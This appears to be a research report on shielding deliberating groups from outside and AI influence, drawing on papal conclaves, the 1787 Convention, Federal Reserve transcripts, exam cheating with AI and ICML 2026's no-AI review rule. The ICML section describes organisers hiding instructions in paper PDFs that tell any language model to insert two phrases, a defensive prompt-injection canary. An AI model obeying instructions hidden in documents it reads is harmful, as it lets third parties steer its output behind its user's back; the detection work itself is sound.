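Everyone who takes part in a conclave promises to keep the voting secret. The cardinals' oath covers the time after the election as well, unless the pope gives permission, as National Catholic Register's *Pope Francis and Conclave Secrecy* explains. After the voting the ballots go into a stove. Even so, detailed vote counts have come out from each of the last three conclaves:

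- In 2005 an anonymous cardinal kept a diary of the conclave that elected Benedict XVI. The journalist Lucio Brunelli published an account based on it in the Italian journal *Limes*.
- For 2013 O'Connell published figures for several ballots. Jorge Bergoglio, who became Pope Francis, had 45 votes in the second round, then 56, 67 and finally 85 out of 115.
- For 2025 Piqué and O'Connell reported that Robert Prevost, now Leo XIV, had between 20 and 30 votes in the first round and 108 in the fourth.

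Nobody can check these figures against an official count, and the people who supplied them may have had favourites to defend. But Francis, who was unusually well placed to know, told an interviewer that in 2005 a group of cardinals had voted for him to block Joseph Ratzinger, who won anyway and became Benedict XVI. Francis argued that popes are free to talk about such things. The National Catholic Register says his remarks can safely be treated as lawful, though on a plain reading of the cardinals' oath he needed Benedict's permission.

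The leaks show that the conclave fails to prevent disclosure. They are not evidence of outside influence, since a cardinal can describe the ballots a year later without having received any outside information during the vote. Leaks could still affect the voting indirectly, because a cardinal who expects his vote to appear in a book may think about how it will look.

The leaks are reassuring in one way. Cardinals have told journalists about the phone, the oversleeping and the cough drop that one of them offered Prevost during the final count. If a government had got a message to a dozen of them between ballots, someone would probably have mentioned that too. This argument is weaker for a message to a single cardinal, who would have good reason to keep quiet.

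Most of the outside influence that Piqué and O'Connell describe came during the days of open meetings before the doors closed. Piqué had written an article reporting that Francis did not want Cardinal Pietro Parolin to succeed him. It circulated among Latin American cardinals who had believed that he did, and they began to consider someone else. O'Connell's sources also said that an online video of Cardinal Luis Antonio Tagle singing John Lennon's "Imagine" cost Tagle many potential supporters. Neither the article nor the video had to get past guards or jammers to reach the cardinals. Journalists may overrate the effect of journalism, however, and Piqué was writing about her own article.

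### Why the Vatican can enforce it

The Vatican has several advantages that few other institutions share:

- The group is small. With 133 electors and 70 to 80 staff, guards had to keep track of a little over 200 people in 2025, and most of the electors had just spent days in meetings together.
- The Vatican is a sovereign state of less than half a square kilometre. It can close its own streets, and its police and the Swiss Guard control every entrance. Private organisers could not copy all of this legally. Most countries restrict jammers to law enforcement, according to Ara, and in Spain a private user can face a fine of up to €20 million.
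- It doesn't last long. The 2025 conclave took less than 24 hours, and other recent ones took two or three days. O.J. Simpson's jurors spent 266 days in isolation.
- The participants believe in the rules. They swear their oath to God with a hand on the Gospels, and many see the election as guided by the Holy Spirit. Some even look forward to the isolation. Cardinal Jean-Paul Vesco of Algiers said that having no phone or computer would be "just an incredible pleasure", according to GMA News' *For a cardinal-elector, brief online disconnection is 'incredible pleasure'*.

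Belief may be the most important of these, because the Vatican relies on it wherever it chooses not to search. But the same oath still binds cardinals in the years after the conclave, when there are no guards or jammers, and they regularly break it.

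## What changes when a drafting body or committee meets behind closed doors?

Members of a closed meeting find it easier to change their minds and make deals. Publicity makes them talk more about principle and prepare more thoroughly, but it also makes them posture and avoid disagreement. Bodies that draft constitutions are the nearest precedent for deliberation about values, because their members choose principles and rules. But drafters have done much more to keep their discussions secret than to keep outside influence away.

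### Philadelphia, 1787

Delegates from 12 states wrote the US Constitution in Philadelphia between May and September 1787. On 29 May they agreed, without debate, that "nothing spoken in the house" could be printed or communicated without permission, according to Teaching American History's *Prioritizing Secrecy*. Only members could look at the official journal, and they needed permission to copy from it, according to Concordia University Irvine's *Tuesday, May 29, 1787*.

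The delegates gave their reasons for the secrecy rule in letters, many of which appear in Farrand's *The Records of the Federal Convention of 1787*. James Madison of Virginia wrote that the rule would "secure unbiassed discussion within doors" and prevent misunderstandings outside. His fellow Virginian George Mason thought "crude and undigested" proposals would give the public a false idea of the finished plan.

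Teaching American History's *Selected Correspondence from the Convention* describes the Convention's secrecy rule as "pretty scrupulously observed". Richard Dobbs Spaight of North Carolina apologised to his governor for writing so seldom, explaining that he could not discuss the Convention and had no other news. Some information still got out. On 10 June Otto, a French diplomat in New York, sent Paris a detailed plan that deputies had given him, with two legislative chambers, a president elected for six years and a power to send troops against disobedient states. The deputies may have talked to him before the Convention adopted the rule, in which case they did not breach it. By 6 September, when the work was nearly finished, Madison felt "little scruple" about revealing the plan to Jefferson (*Letter from James Madison to Thomas Jefferson (1787)*).

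The rule did not confine anyone. Letters in Farrand show how much contact the delegates had with other people before and during the Convention:

- Mason stayed at the Indian Queen, an inn on Fourth Street. Several delegates had their wives with them, and others sent for theirs.
- While they waited for enough states to arrive, the Virginians met for two or three hours a day to agree on a common position. Mason also talked politics with former army officers who were in town for a meeting of their own society. According to Otto, the government owed these officers money, and they wanted to give George Washington the powers of a king.
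- Merchants in Rhode Island, which had refused to send delegates, wrote to the Convention, and the delegates heard their letter on 28 May. In June another Rhode Islander wrote to Washington, who was presiding, to denounce the state's legislature.

A judge would have dismissed jurors for much less. The secrecy rule did block some influence indirectly, because delegates couldn't get advice on a proposal they weren't allowed to describe. Luther Martin of Maryland, quoted in The New American, later complained that the rule had kept members from corresponding with people in their states.

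Even sealing the building would not have shut out influences that had already reached the delegates. The physician Benjamin Rush wrote on 2 June that a recent book by John Adams, who was then in London, had spread such excellent principles that the Convention would almost certainly adopt a strong federal legislature.

### Elster's comparison with the French assembly of 1789

*Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (Elster, 1995) treats the Philadelphia convention, held behind closed doors, as the opposite extreme from the assembly that wrote France's first constitution between 1789 and 1791, which debated in public.

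Elster distinguishes between discussion changing members' preferences and members misrepresenting their preferences by arguing and voting for something they don't want. He expects secrecy to encourage real changes of mind, because nobody has to back down in front of an audience. Madison made the same argument years after the Constitutional Convention, saying that members who had committed themselves publicly would have felt obliged to stay consistent.

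Elster also sees a drawback to secrecy. Members can simply bargain in private, whereas in public they have to present their proposals as good for everyone. Publicity removes the appearance of bargaining, but it also encourages members to be stubborn, outbid each other and perform for the audience.

The Philadelphia records contain both good arguments and hard bargaining. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts wanted to make sure new western states could never outnumber the Atlantic ones. Roger Sherman of Connecticut replied that the delegates' own grandchildren might live in the west. Mason argued that fairness required the other states to treat the western states as equals if they joined. But when the small states demanded equal votes in the Senate, Gunning Bedford of Delaware said they might find a foreign ally if they were refused. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania answered that if persuasion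 did not unite the country, "the sword will", and mentioned the gallows. Both sides later rephrased their threats as warnings.

In France, speakers always appealed to the public interest. Many also spoke and voted against their real opinions because they were afraid. Radical members insisted on roll-call votes, which let people circulate lists in Paris of members who had opposed radical measures. Elster thinks this fear contributed a great deal to the defeat of proposals for a second chamber and an absolute royal veto.

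Publicity kept bargaining out of the debates, but members could still bargain in private. In late August 1789, three leading members privately offered their opponent Jean-Joseph Mounier both the second chamber and the absolute veto. In return, they wanted the king to give up his right to dissolve the assembly, the upper chamber to have only a delaying veto, and regular conventions to revise the constitution. Mounier refused, saying he would not make concessions on a matter of principle, though later historians attributed his refusal to overconfidence.

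The two cases fit Elster's argument, but they differ in much more than publicity. The French assembly had more than a thousand members, while 55 delegates attended in Philadelphia. Royal troops were stationed near Versailles, where the assembly first met, and angry crowds gathered in Paris. A public meeting in a quiet town would not frighten its members in the same way. The French assembly also wasn't purely a public meeting. *The Bureaus of the French Constituent Assembly of 1789* (1936) describes its experiments with small discussion groups.

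The evidence that secrecy helped delegates change their minds comes largely from Madison, who supported the secrecy rule and wrote the fullest notes of the debates. The letters and speeches show that the delegates could argue well in private, but nobody can know how they would have argued in public.

Elster concludes that Philadelphia had too little publicity and the French assembly too much. He recommends private committees followed by public debates of the full assembly, and thinks Spain may have come closest to the right balance in 1978. The Spanish drafters kept their committee work secret and let parties submit drafts of individual provisions but not of a whole constitution. Elster also advises assemblies to meet away from capitals and major cities, with no troops nearby, to limit outside influence, which was not the aim of the Philadelphia rule.

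### What the Federal Reserve's transcripts show

The best quantitative evidence on secrecy comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. It has 19 members, 12 of whom vote at a time. Staff had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the recordings were later erased. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members assumed from then on that the public would eventually read everything they said.

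Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), warned Congress that publishing transcripts of its meetings could reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tested this in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* by comparing discussions before and after members discovered that transcripts had been kept. Members had spoken freely in the earlier meetings because they didn't expect anyone to read a transcript, so researchers can now see how the committee talked in private.

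The main comparison covers 1989 to 1997 and the 19 people who were members when the news broke. It separates two parts of each meeting. Members first describe the state of the economy, which they have spent weeks preparing to do. They then discuss what to do about interest rates. Greenspan opened this discussion with his own proposal, so the others had to react to it on the spot.

Hansen and colleagues counted words, statements, questions and numbers. They measured content with a topic model, an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and each speech is a mixture of topics. Suppose a member spends 60% of a speech on inflation, where "price" makes up 5% of the words, and 40% on trade, where it makes up 1%. Under the model, "price" should make up 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1% = 3.4% of the speech. Using 40 topics, they measured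 how widely each member ranged across topics and how closely the member's mix of topics matched the committee's average.

Hansen and colleagues also needed a measure of disagreement, because members rarely voted against Greenspan. An earlier researcher had read the transcripts and recorded 1,205 cases of members agreeing or disagreeing aloud with Greenspan's proposals. The team worked out which topics were associated with disagreement, then used the topics each member discussed to estimate the chance that the member would agree with Greenspan.

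After October 1993, members made 16% fewer statements in the policy discussion and asked 29% fewer questions, but used 30% more words. The meetings had become more scripted. Other factors could explain some of this. The economy was changing, and the Federal Reserve had begun to edit its transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interruptions.

To deal with this problem, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with more experienced ones in the same meetings. Newer members have more reason to worry about how they look, because outsiders know less about their ability. The comparison cancels out anything that affected everyone equally, such as a recession. The table shows how much more a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve, as a percentage of the average before the discovery.

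| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | −52% |
| Concentration on a few topics | No clear difference | +9% |
| Estimated chance of going along with Greenspan | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more. They cited more figures, and in the discussion of the economy they raised topics that their colleagues did not. In the discussion of interest rates, they participated less and stayed closer to the group. Almost all these differences disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with a false date, October 1990, which suggests the differences weren't part of an existing trend.

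The evidence for less participation is stronger than the evidence for less dissent. The 3.5% increase is small, and it was not statistically significant in the analysis with 70 topics instead of 40. There was also no significant difference between newcomers and veterans when the hand-recorded disagreements were used directly.

To find out which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence by how closely other members' later topics resembled that member's earlier ones. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including on Greenspan. They conclude from this that better preparation outweighed conformity, but they don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

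Part of this result may have another explanation. One measure compares a member's topics in one policy discussion with everyone's topics in the next. If the committee keeps returning to the same subjects, a newcomer who sticks to the usual agenda will look influential without having persuaded anyone. A second measure, which compares the economic discussion with the policy discussion later in the same meeting, is less vulnerable to this problem because newcomers' topics had become more distinctive in the economic discussion. Newcomers' influence on the whole committee rose by 2% to 7% on this second measure, depending on how the researchers calculated similarity.

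The study covers disclosure but not isolation, because committee members read staff forecasts and followed the news both before and after 1993. Its subjects were also professionals with reputations to protect, and ordinary citizens on a panel might respond less strongly to disclosure. Still, it shows that even a promise to publish in five years can change how people talk, so organisers can't assume that a long delay will preserve frank discussion.

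The Bank of England has tried to get the benefits of both secrecy and publicity. Its rate-setters debate freely on the first day of their meeting and read out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, but not the first, after an eight-year delay.

### Can open ratification make up for closed drafting?

People who live under a constitution may reasonably want to know why its drafters chose it. Teaching American History's *The Rules of the Convention* reports that Jefferson, who was in Paris in 1787, called the Philadelphia convention's secrecy rule "so abominable a precedent" and thought that only good intentions and ignorance of the value of public discussion could excuse it. Some twentieth-century historians went further and saw the secrecy as evidence that an elite had betrayed the majority.

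Teaching American History defends the Constitutional Convention's secrecy rule by comparing the delegates to a trial jury, whose members deliberate in private so that they can be candid. But a criminal trial is normally public until the jury retires, so outsiders know what evidence the jurors heard. The public couldn't follow any of the Convention's proceedings.

Defenders of the Constitutional Convention's secrecy usually reply that it let the delegates change their minds while drafting, but didn't give them the last word. After they published the Constitution in September 1787, state conventions debated whether to accept it. These conventions were open to the public and widely reported in newspapers, and each included at least one of the Philadelphia delegates. The process took about 11 months, according to AEI's *The American Revolution and the Constitution*.

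The Constitution could have failed at ratification, and the opposition helped bring about the Bill of Rights. But the state conventions could only recommend changes and had to accept or reject the text as a whole, including the compromises that delegates had made in private. One of these prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808. In *The Landholder*, a series of essays supporting ratification, Ellsworth defended setting a future date as the only step the Convention could have taken. The clause remained after the text was published, and the people it harmed most had no vote.

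The earlier secrecy also made the public debate worse. Mason refused to sign the Constitution and published his reasons in *Objections to the Proposed Constitution*. Oliver Ellsworth, a delegate from Connecticut, told newspaper readers that these were not the objections Mason had made in the Convention. Readers couldn't check, because the notes of Robert Yates, a New York delegate, were not published until 1821 (*Farrand on the Federal Convention of 1787*), and Madison's came out only after his death. Drafters who want both candour and an informed vote could publish their reasons, including the arguments they rejected, without saying who made them.

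Open ratification also ends the isolation. If a panel wrote an alignment target without AI and then put it to a public vote, many voters would ask a chatbot to explain it, quite possibly one made by a company that would have to follow the target.

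## How well do supervised exams keep AI out?

Supervised exams probably keep AI away from most candidates, but some determined cheats still use it, and nobody knows how many. Exams are the largest working system for separating people from AI while they think. In 2026, 12.9 million people registered for China's university entrance exam, the gaokao, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026).

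### What each control is meant to stop

Exam halls combine several controls because each stops a different kind of cheating. Wearable devices and language models that run offline on a phone weaken some of these controls.

| Control | Threat it meets | What wearables and offline models change |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Someone else sits the exam | Nothing |
| Surrendered devices | Candidates look up answers or ask a chatbot | A camera fits in glasses or behind a button, so officials have to inspect clothing too |
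| Invigilators | Candidates use notes or phones, or talk | A hidden camera gives invigilators less to notice |
| Spaced seating | Candidates copy from a neighbour | A candidate with a chatbot doesn't need a neighbour |
| Signal blocking or detection | Candidates contact a helper or a chatbot | An offline model sends and receives nothing |
| Penalties | Candidates decide the risk is worth taking | Harder detection makes the penalty less of a deterrent |

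Most countries restrict signal jammers like those the Vatican reportedly uses, so exam organisers often try to detect signals instead of blocking them. Neither method works against a phone in flight mode with a language model stored on it, so officials have to find the phone itself. A model small enough to run on a phone is weaker than one in a data centre, but it can answer many school-level questions.

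Smart glasses are hard to ban because they look like ordinary glasses, which many candidates need to read the paper. Several Chinese provinces inspected candidates' eyewear in June 2026, according to CNA's *Smart glasses off, please* (2026). People's Daily Online's *Multiple regions update gaokao security rules, smart glasses banned* (2026) reports that the authorities treat bringing smart glasses into the exam room as cheating. This means they don't have to prove that a candidate used the glasses.

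### Unsupervised exams: 33 invented students

For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues submitted answers written entirely by AI to unsupervised exams in five undergraduate psychology modules at the University of Reading, without telling the markers. They attributed the answers to 33 invented students, according to Scimex's *AI-generated exam submissions evade detection at reputable university*.

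The markers failed to detect 94% of the AI submissions. On average, the AI submissions scored half a grade boundary higher than real students' work. Scarfe and colleagues also compared each module's AI submissions with randomly drawn sets of real students' work of the same size, and the AI set scored higher 83.4% of the time.

The test covered one subject at one university, and some of the real students may also have used AI, which would muddy the comparison of grades. Language models have also improved greatly since then. But the 94% is good evidence that experienced readers can't reliably recognise AI in finished work, so an organiser who wants to keep AI out has to supervise people while they work.

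### What South Korea found when it searched harder

South Korea's College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT) takes one day and strongly influences which university a candidate can attend. The government had about 75,000 invigilators and 8,400 extra staff for the exam on 19 November 2026, which had 551,864 applicants, according to The Korea Herald's *Over half million students take Suneung amid AI cheating concerns* (2026). That is about one official for every seven applicants. Officials checked every pair of glasses and handed out stickers to cover buttons that might hide a camera.

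The government also sent emergency alerts to phones across the country. These set off a loud alarm even on a muted phone, so a phone that a candidate had kept would give itself away. The Korea Times' *Over 110 caught with illegal electronic devices during CSAT* (2026) explains how the authorities found the 111 device cases they announced the next day:

- Three emergency alerts led to 54 cases: 31 after the first, 11 after the second and 12 after the third.
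- Other methods, such as detecting Wi-Fi signals, led to 52.
- Officials caught five candidates in the act of using a device.

The number of smart-device cases later rose to 112, compared with 31 a year earlier, according to IANS's *Exam misconduct cases in S. Korea rise 70 pc* (2026). That is about one applicant in 4,900. The figure measures rule-breaking with devices, not AI use. Some of these candidates may have forgotten they had a phone, as the cardinal in the Sistine Chapel apparently did.

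The government was searching much harder, so the increase doesn't show that cheating more than tripled. Enforcement may have become stricter in general. Cases of candidates writing after the final bell, which has nothing to do with AI, rose from 25 to 127, a bigger increase than for smart devices.

South Korea's education ministry filed criminal complaints against six candidates. Three had photographed questions with smartphones in the toilets, where invigilators could not watch them. Xinhua's *Cheating cases in S. Korea's college entrance exam surge nearly 70 pct* (2026) reports that the ministry plans to use metal detectors at the entrances and is developing radio-frequency detectors for exam halls. The metal detectors should be more useful against offline AI models, because they can find a phone that isn't transmitting.

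Stricter supervision also causes problems. A loud alarm disturbs honest candidates, and the president told officials to consider giving them more time if the disruption was serious, according to Jung (2026), in *CSAT anti-cheating measures draw more ridicule than reassurance*. Jung criticised the government for announcing the measures at the last minute and said it should have tested the tools and rehearsed the procedures. In a survey reported by Edaily's *수능감독 교사 98% “3교시 이상 감독”* (2026), more than 87% of the teachers who invigilated said they had too little time to prepare, and 98% had supervised at least three sessions. Invigilators also have a reason to ignore doubtful cases, because reporting cheating can lead to complaints and lawsuits from parents, according to Seoul Shinmun's *잡으면 소송, 놔두면 커닝… 수능 감독관들의 딜레마* (2026).

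### The cheat who came first

The government had tightened the rules because of Han Won-seok, the top scorer in that year's national exam for tax accountants. Four days before the CSAT, Han admitted that he had photographed the questions with a miniature camera, sent them to an AI system and read the answers on a smartphone. He had used the same method in the first stage of the exam for certified public accountants.

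Four invigilators supervised Han over the two stages of the tax exam, and none noticed anything suspicious, according to *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI* (Jung, 2026). The agency that runs the exam at first found no concrete evidence of cheating either. Han got into trouble because he answered 159 of 160 questions correctly in the first stage, which tax professionals considered close to impossible, then posted his scores online and described how he had supposedly taught himself.

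If Han had aimed for 120 correct answers and kept quiet, he would probably still be on track to become a tax accountant. Official figures for cheating leave out anyone who cheated that discreetly. The known cases of juror misconduct are incomplete in a similar way, since most came to light because someone talked.

Supervision also failed at Seoul National University in 2025, when students used AI during an on-campus statistics exam. Times Higher Education's *Mass cheating case exposes South Korea’s assessment crisis* reports that administrators considered cancelling the results and holding the exam again.

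### Why ACCA gave up on most remote exams

In a remote exam, an invigilator or a computer program watches candidates at home through a webcam, and software often restricts what they can do on the computer. Exam bodies adopted this widely during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its weakness is that candidates control the room, so they can keep a phone or a helper just outside the camera's view.

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global professional body based in Britain, has reversed course on remote exams. From March 2026, candidates must take all its scheduled exams in centres, except in countries that don't have one, according to ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*. ACCA stopped selling most remote places for on-demand exams on 4 November 2025, with the same exception. Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026)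 adds that ACCA may also allow remote exams for medical reasons.

ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, said that cheating methods had become more sophisticated than the available safeguards. ACCA said AI had brought the problem to a "tipping point". Its view is significant because it had years of experience with remote supervision and a commercial reason to keep it, since remote exams are convenient for students around the world. But its explanation doesn't include a cheating rate, so it doesn't show how much worse remote exams were.

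Students have to travel further as a result. Northern Ireland has one centre, Devon and Cornwall have none, and one student faced a 280-mile round trip, according to PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*. Some students planned to watch whether pass rates fell in March 2026. A fall could result from less cheating, but also from candidates being tired from travelling or from a change in who entered.

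An AI-free panel would face the same choice. Meeting by video would make it much easier to recruit parents, carers and people in remote areas, but organisers would have little idea what else was on members' screens.

### Switching off AI outside the exam hall

Several Chinese AI companies disabled features during the gaokao in 2025 and again in 2026 to help protect the exam. Before the 2026 exam, customer service for ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, said the app would work normally except for functions such as answering questions from photographs, according to Sina's *高考期间AI工具将禁用”？* (2026).

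On the first morning of the gaokao, China's college entrance exam, two reporters outside a school in Shenzhen sent Doubao an image of a practice paper (Wu and Huo, 2026, *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*). On an iPhone, the app displayed a message that the feature was closed during the exam for fairness and would reopen after each session. On a Huawei phone, the upload failed. After the exam had started, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qianwen and DeepSeek also declined to answer questions about the image.

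This was a quick check with one practice paper, so it doesn't show how often the block fails. A candidate might get around the block by typing the question, and companies can't control offline models. Still, the block works on devices that invigilators have missed, and it causes little disruption because most other users lose only one feature for a few hours.

This approach would be difficult to copy for deliberation about values. Software can recognise a photograph of an exam paper, and AI companies know when exams take place, but a panel member who asks whether honesty matters more than kindness looks like any other user. A company could instead suspend the accounts of members who agreed to it, but the panel would then depend on the cooperation of companies whose AI systems it was supposed to guide.

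Some governments instead cut off the internet during school exams. Iraq, Syria and Algeria have done this nationwide, usually for a few hours at a time, mainly to stop leaked questions and answers from spreading.

An internet shutdown imposes a cost on everyone who needs to be online at that time. A simple way to estimate the cost is to multiply the value of online activity by the time lost. If a country produces $1 billion a day and 5% of that depends on being online, losing half a working day costs up to $25 million, and ten such days cost up to $250 million. The real loss would be smaller if customers postponed their purchases, but larger if foreign clients took their business elsewhere. Despite this cost, a shutdown doesn't affect a language model that a candidate has already downloaded.

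### The exam setters who disappear for 40 days

The people who write the CSAT are isolated much more strictly than the people who take it. In early to mid-October 2026, about 500 writers and reviewers and 280 administrative staff moved into an undisclosed building, according to The Korea Times' *CSAT exam writers to be released after 40 days of isolation* (2026). They could not leave or use phones, tablets or Bluetooth earphones until the exam ended at 5:45 p.m. on 19 November, and they could go online only to look up material for the questions.

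The main paper had gone to the printers earlier in November, but the setters stayed because they knew what was in it. They also had to write a second paper of the same length in case an emergency delayed the exam. Their confinement therefore serves mainly to prevent leaks, although it also keeps out people who might want to influence the questions.

India's medical entrance exam shows the risk of letting exam setters go home at night. Three teachers worked on the 2026 paper in a secure area, but could leave to sleep at home and give private lessons before returning the next day. *CBI probe reveals crucial NTA lapse that led to NEET paper leak* (The Week, 2026) reports that India's Central Bureau of Investigation believes they memorised the questions and gave them to a small group of students. The questions then spread through several states on WhatsApp, and the authorities cancelled the exam.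 After a leak in 2024, the organisers had improved how they transported and handled the papers, Telangana Today (2026) reports, but those changes could not stop people from memorising questions and passing them on.

Breaches by South Korean exam setters have mostly happened before or after confinement. In 2023 the education ministry accused 24 teachers of selling questions to private cramming schools before or after helping to write the CSAT or its official practice exams. Four had allegedly hidden their earlier sales to be chosen as setters, according to The Korea Times' *In Korea, 24 teachers caught illegally selling exam questions to private educators* (2023).

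A teacher in Gwangju became a setter for the 2022 exam after falsely declaring that they had written no commercial practice material in the previous three years. The teacher then sold questions nine more times for 20 million won, about $15,000, according to Asia Business Daily's *Two Gwangju Teachers Caught Selling College Entrance Exam Questions*. Asia Business Daily's *Daechi and Mokdong Current Teachers Trade Questions with Private Education Companies* reports that a state audit found 249 teachers, only some of whom had been setters, had received 21.3 billion won from the wider trade in questions. Confining setters for forty days did not address these business relationships, and the organisers relied on honest answers to screen for them when choosing setters.

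Isolation may also have made one exam worse. The setters check 400 to 500 commercial workbooks, including editions published during their confinement, and discard any question that looks too similar to a published one. In 2025 they had to replace several English questions at the last minute. Oh Seung-geol, who then ran the institute responsible for the exam, later said the rush had prevented them from checking the difficulty properly. Only 3.11% of candidates got the top grade in English, against the institute's usual target of 7% to 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Insiders expose flaws in Korea's college entrance exam* (2026). A confined group can't try a new question on ordinary students without revealing it, so it has to judge the difficulty itself.

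### Why a panel is harder to supervise than an exam

An exam measures what one person can do without help, usually in a few hours and against known answers. Silence and isolation suit that purpose. Members of a panel have to talk to each other, so someone who consulted a chatbot the night before can repeat its arguments without bringing a device into the room. Panel members also need new information and time to think about it, so organizers have more documents to check and more evenings to supervise.

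Exams don't try to remove AI's earlier influence either. One gaokao candidate whom Xinhua interviewed photographed her mistakes during revision and had an AI tool explain them and produce similar questions. If she learned physics that way, she still knows it, and the exam measures her knowledge correctly. But if a panel member got their views on euthanasia from a chatbot before the deliberation, supervising the room wouldn't remove that influence.

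People could tell from Han's score that he had cheated because they knew how hard the exam was and how well an honest candidate could expect to do. A panel on AI's values has no answer key, so a member who had relied on a chatbot throughout might only seem unusually well prepared.

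## What happens when people promise to work without AI and no one watches?

Many people who promise to work without AI use it anyway, and organisers catch only a small share of them. The best evidence comes from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where thousands of researchers agreed to review papers without AI. They worked alone on their own computers, so nobody could collect their phones or watch them as an exam invigilator would.

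### Two rules at one conference

Researchers submitted 24,661 papers to ICML 2026. In peer review, other researchers read each paper, score it and recommend whether to accept it. ICML had banned AI from reviewing in 2025, but its reviewers disagreed about the ban. In a survey of 74 past reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to use AI, according to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*. The organisers therefore adopted two rules:

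- No-AI rule: reviewers could not use language models at any stage. ICML made an exception for unintended use inside ordinary tools, such as search engines and spell-checkers.
- Limited-AI rule: reviewers could use a language model to understand the paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

ICML asked 16,824 reviewers which rule on AI use they preferred. About 16% chose the no-AI rule, 34% chose the limited-AI rule and 50% accepted either (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). Nobody who preferred to use AI had to follow the no-AI rule, though another 486 reviewers who joined late had no choice about it.

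The reviewers' consent was not entirely free. One author of each paper had to serve as a reviewer, and authors who wanted their own paper reviewed without AI had to be willing to review other papers without it. All reviewers ticked a box on the review form to confirm that they had followed their rule. The form included a warning that ICML could reject their own papers if they had not.

### Hidden instructions in the papers

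The organisers wanted evidence that did not depend on guessing from a review's style. They explain their method in general terms in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026):

1. For each paper, they picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF that told any language model to include both phrases in its review. A person reading the PDF would not see it.
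3. They searched the finished reviews for the two phrases.
4. Someone checked every match by hand, in case a reviewer had noticed the instruction and was simply mentioning it.

A list of 170,000 phrases gives about 14 billion possible pairs, so an honest reviewer is very unlikely to use the right pair by accident. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false flag across all the reviews under the no-AI rule.

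ICML flagged and deleted 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because each had used the phrases in more than half of their reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing because they had submitted a paper, and ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the 795 reviews that ICML caught breaking its no-AI rule as about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use some AI. The 795 are 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the no-AI rule. About 11,000 reviewers were bound by that rule, and ICML caught between 4% and 5% of them breaking it at least once.

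These figures are a minimum. To get caught, a reviewer had to give the PDF to a language model, the model had to follow the hidden instruction, and the reviewer had to paste in the answer without removing the phrases. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The method was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period, so a careful reviewer could easily avoid being caught. The organisers say it may catch only the most careless copying.

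### How many reviewers really used AI?

Kim and colleagues made two other estimates. They surveyed reviewers anonymously in July 2026 and ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. The table compares the results. The detector figures come from reviewers who had said they would accept either rule, and ICML then assigned them to one at random.

| Measure | No-AI rule | Limited-AI rule |
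|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who said they had used AI | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews the detector classed as partly or wholly AI-written | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The survey left out people ICML had already caught. If its respondents were typical of the rest, about 26% of reviewers under the no-AI rule used AI, and the hidden phrases exposed fewer than one in five of them. The true share of reviewers who used AI could well be higher. Only about 1,500 people answered the survey, the conference's best-rated reviewers were overrepresented, and some people won't admit to breaking a rule even anonymously.

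The detector's figure is harder to interpret, because the detector can misclassify a review and some of the AI text may come from grammar tools that the rule allowed. But the figure is high enough to suggest that the survey missed a lot of AI use.

Much of this use was milder than asking a chatbot for a verdict. Of the reviewers who used AI under either rule, 74% used it to polish their writing and 67% to understand the paper. An organiser who mainly cares about who makes the judgment might tolerate the polishing. Polishing would matter more for a panel on AI's values, because writing assistants can shift their users' opinions.

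ICML also had a rule for area chairs, who supervise the reviewers. Its instructions for them said that generative AI was "not permitted in any form", but they may not have known this. Kim and colleagues write that area chairs received no specific guidance, and 75 of the 160 who answered the survey had used AI in that role.

### Did the no-AI rule change any decisions?

ICML had planned from the start to compare the two rules. Among 16,877 papers whose authors allowed AI, it switched a random tenth to the no-AI rule. The switch made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. ICML accepted 27.0% of the switched papers and 26.5% of the others. On a scale from 1 to 6, the switched papers scored 3.31 on average and the others 3.32. Reviews of the papers that stayed under the limited-AI rule were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, perhaps partly because of their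 length.

Kim and colleagues also compared 940 papers that had reviews from people randomly assigned to each rule. The scores were again nearly identical, with a margin of error of about 0.07 points.

Because so many reviewers broke the no-AI rule, these results compare reviews written under two rules, not reviews written with and without AI. According to the detector, the no-AI rule kept AI out of only about 13 more reviews per 100 than the other rule did. Even if AI had raised each of those scores by half a point, the average would have moved by about 0.065 points, within the margin of error. According to the reviewers themselves, the rule reduced AI use much more. If they are right, the experiment could have detected a much smaller effect of AI on scores.

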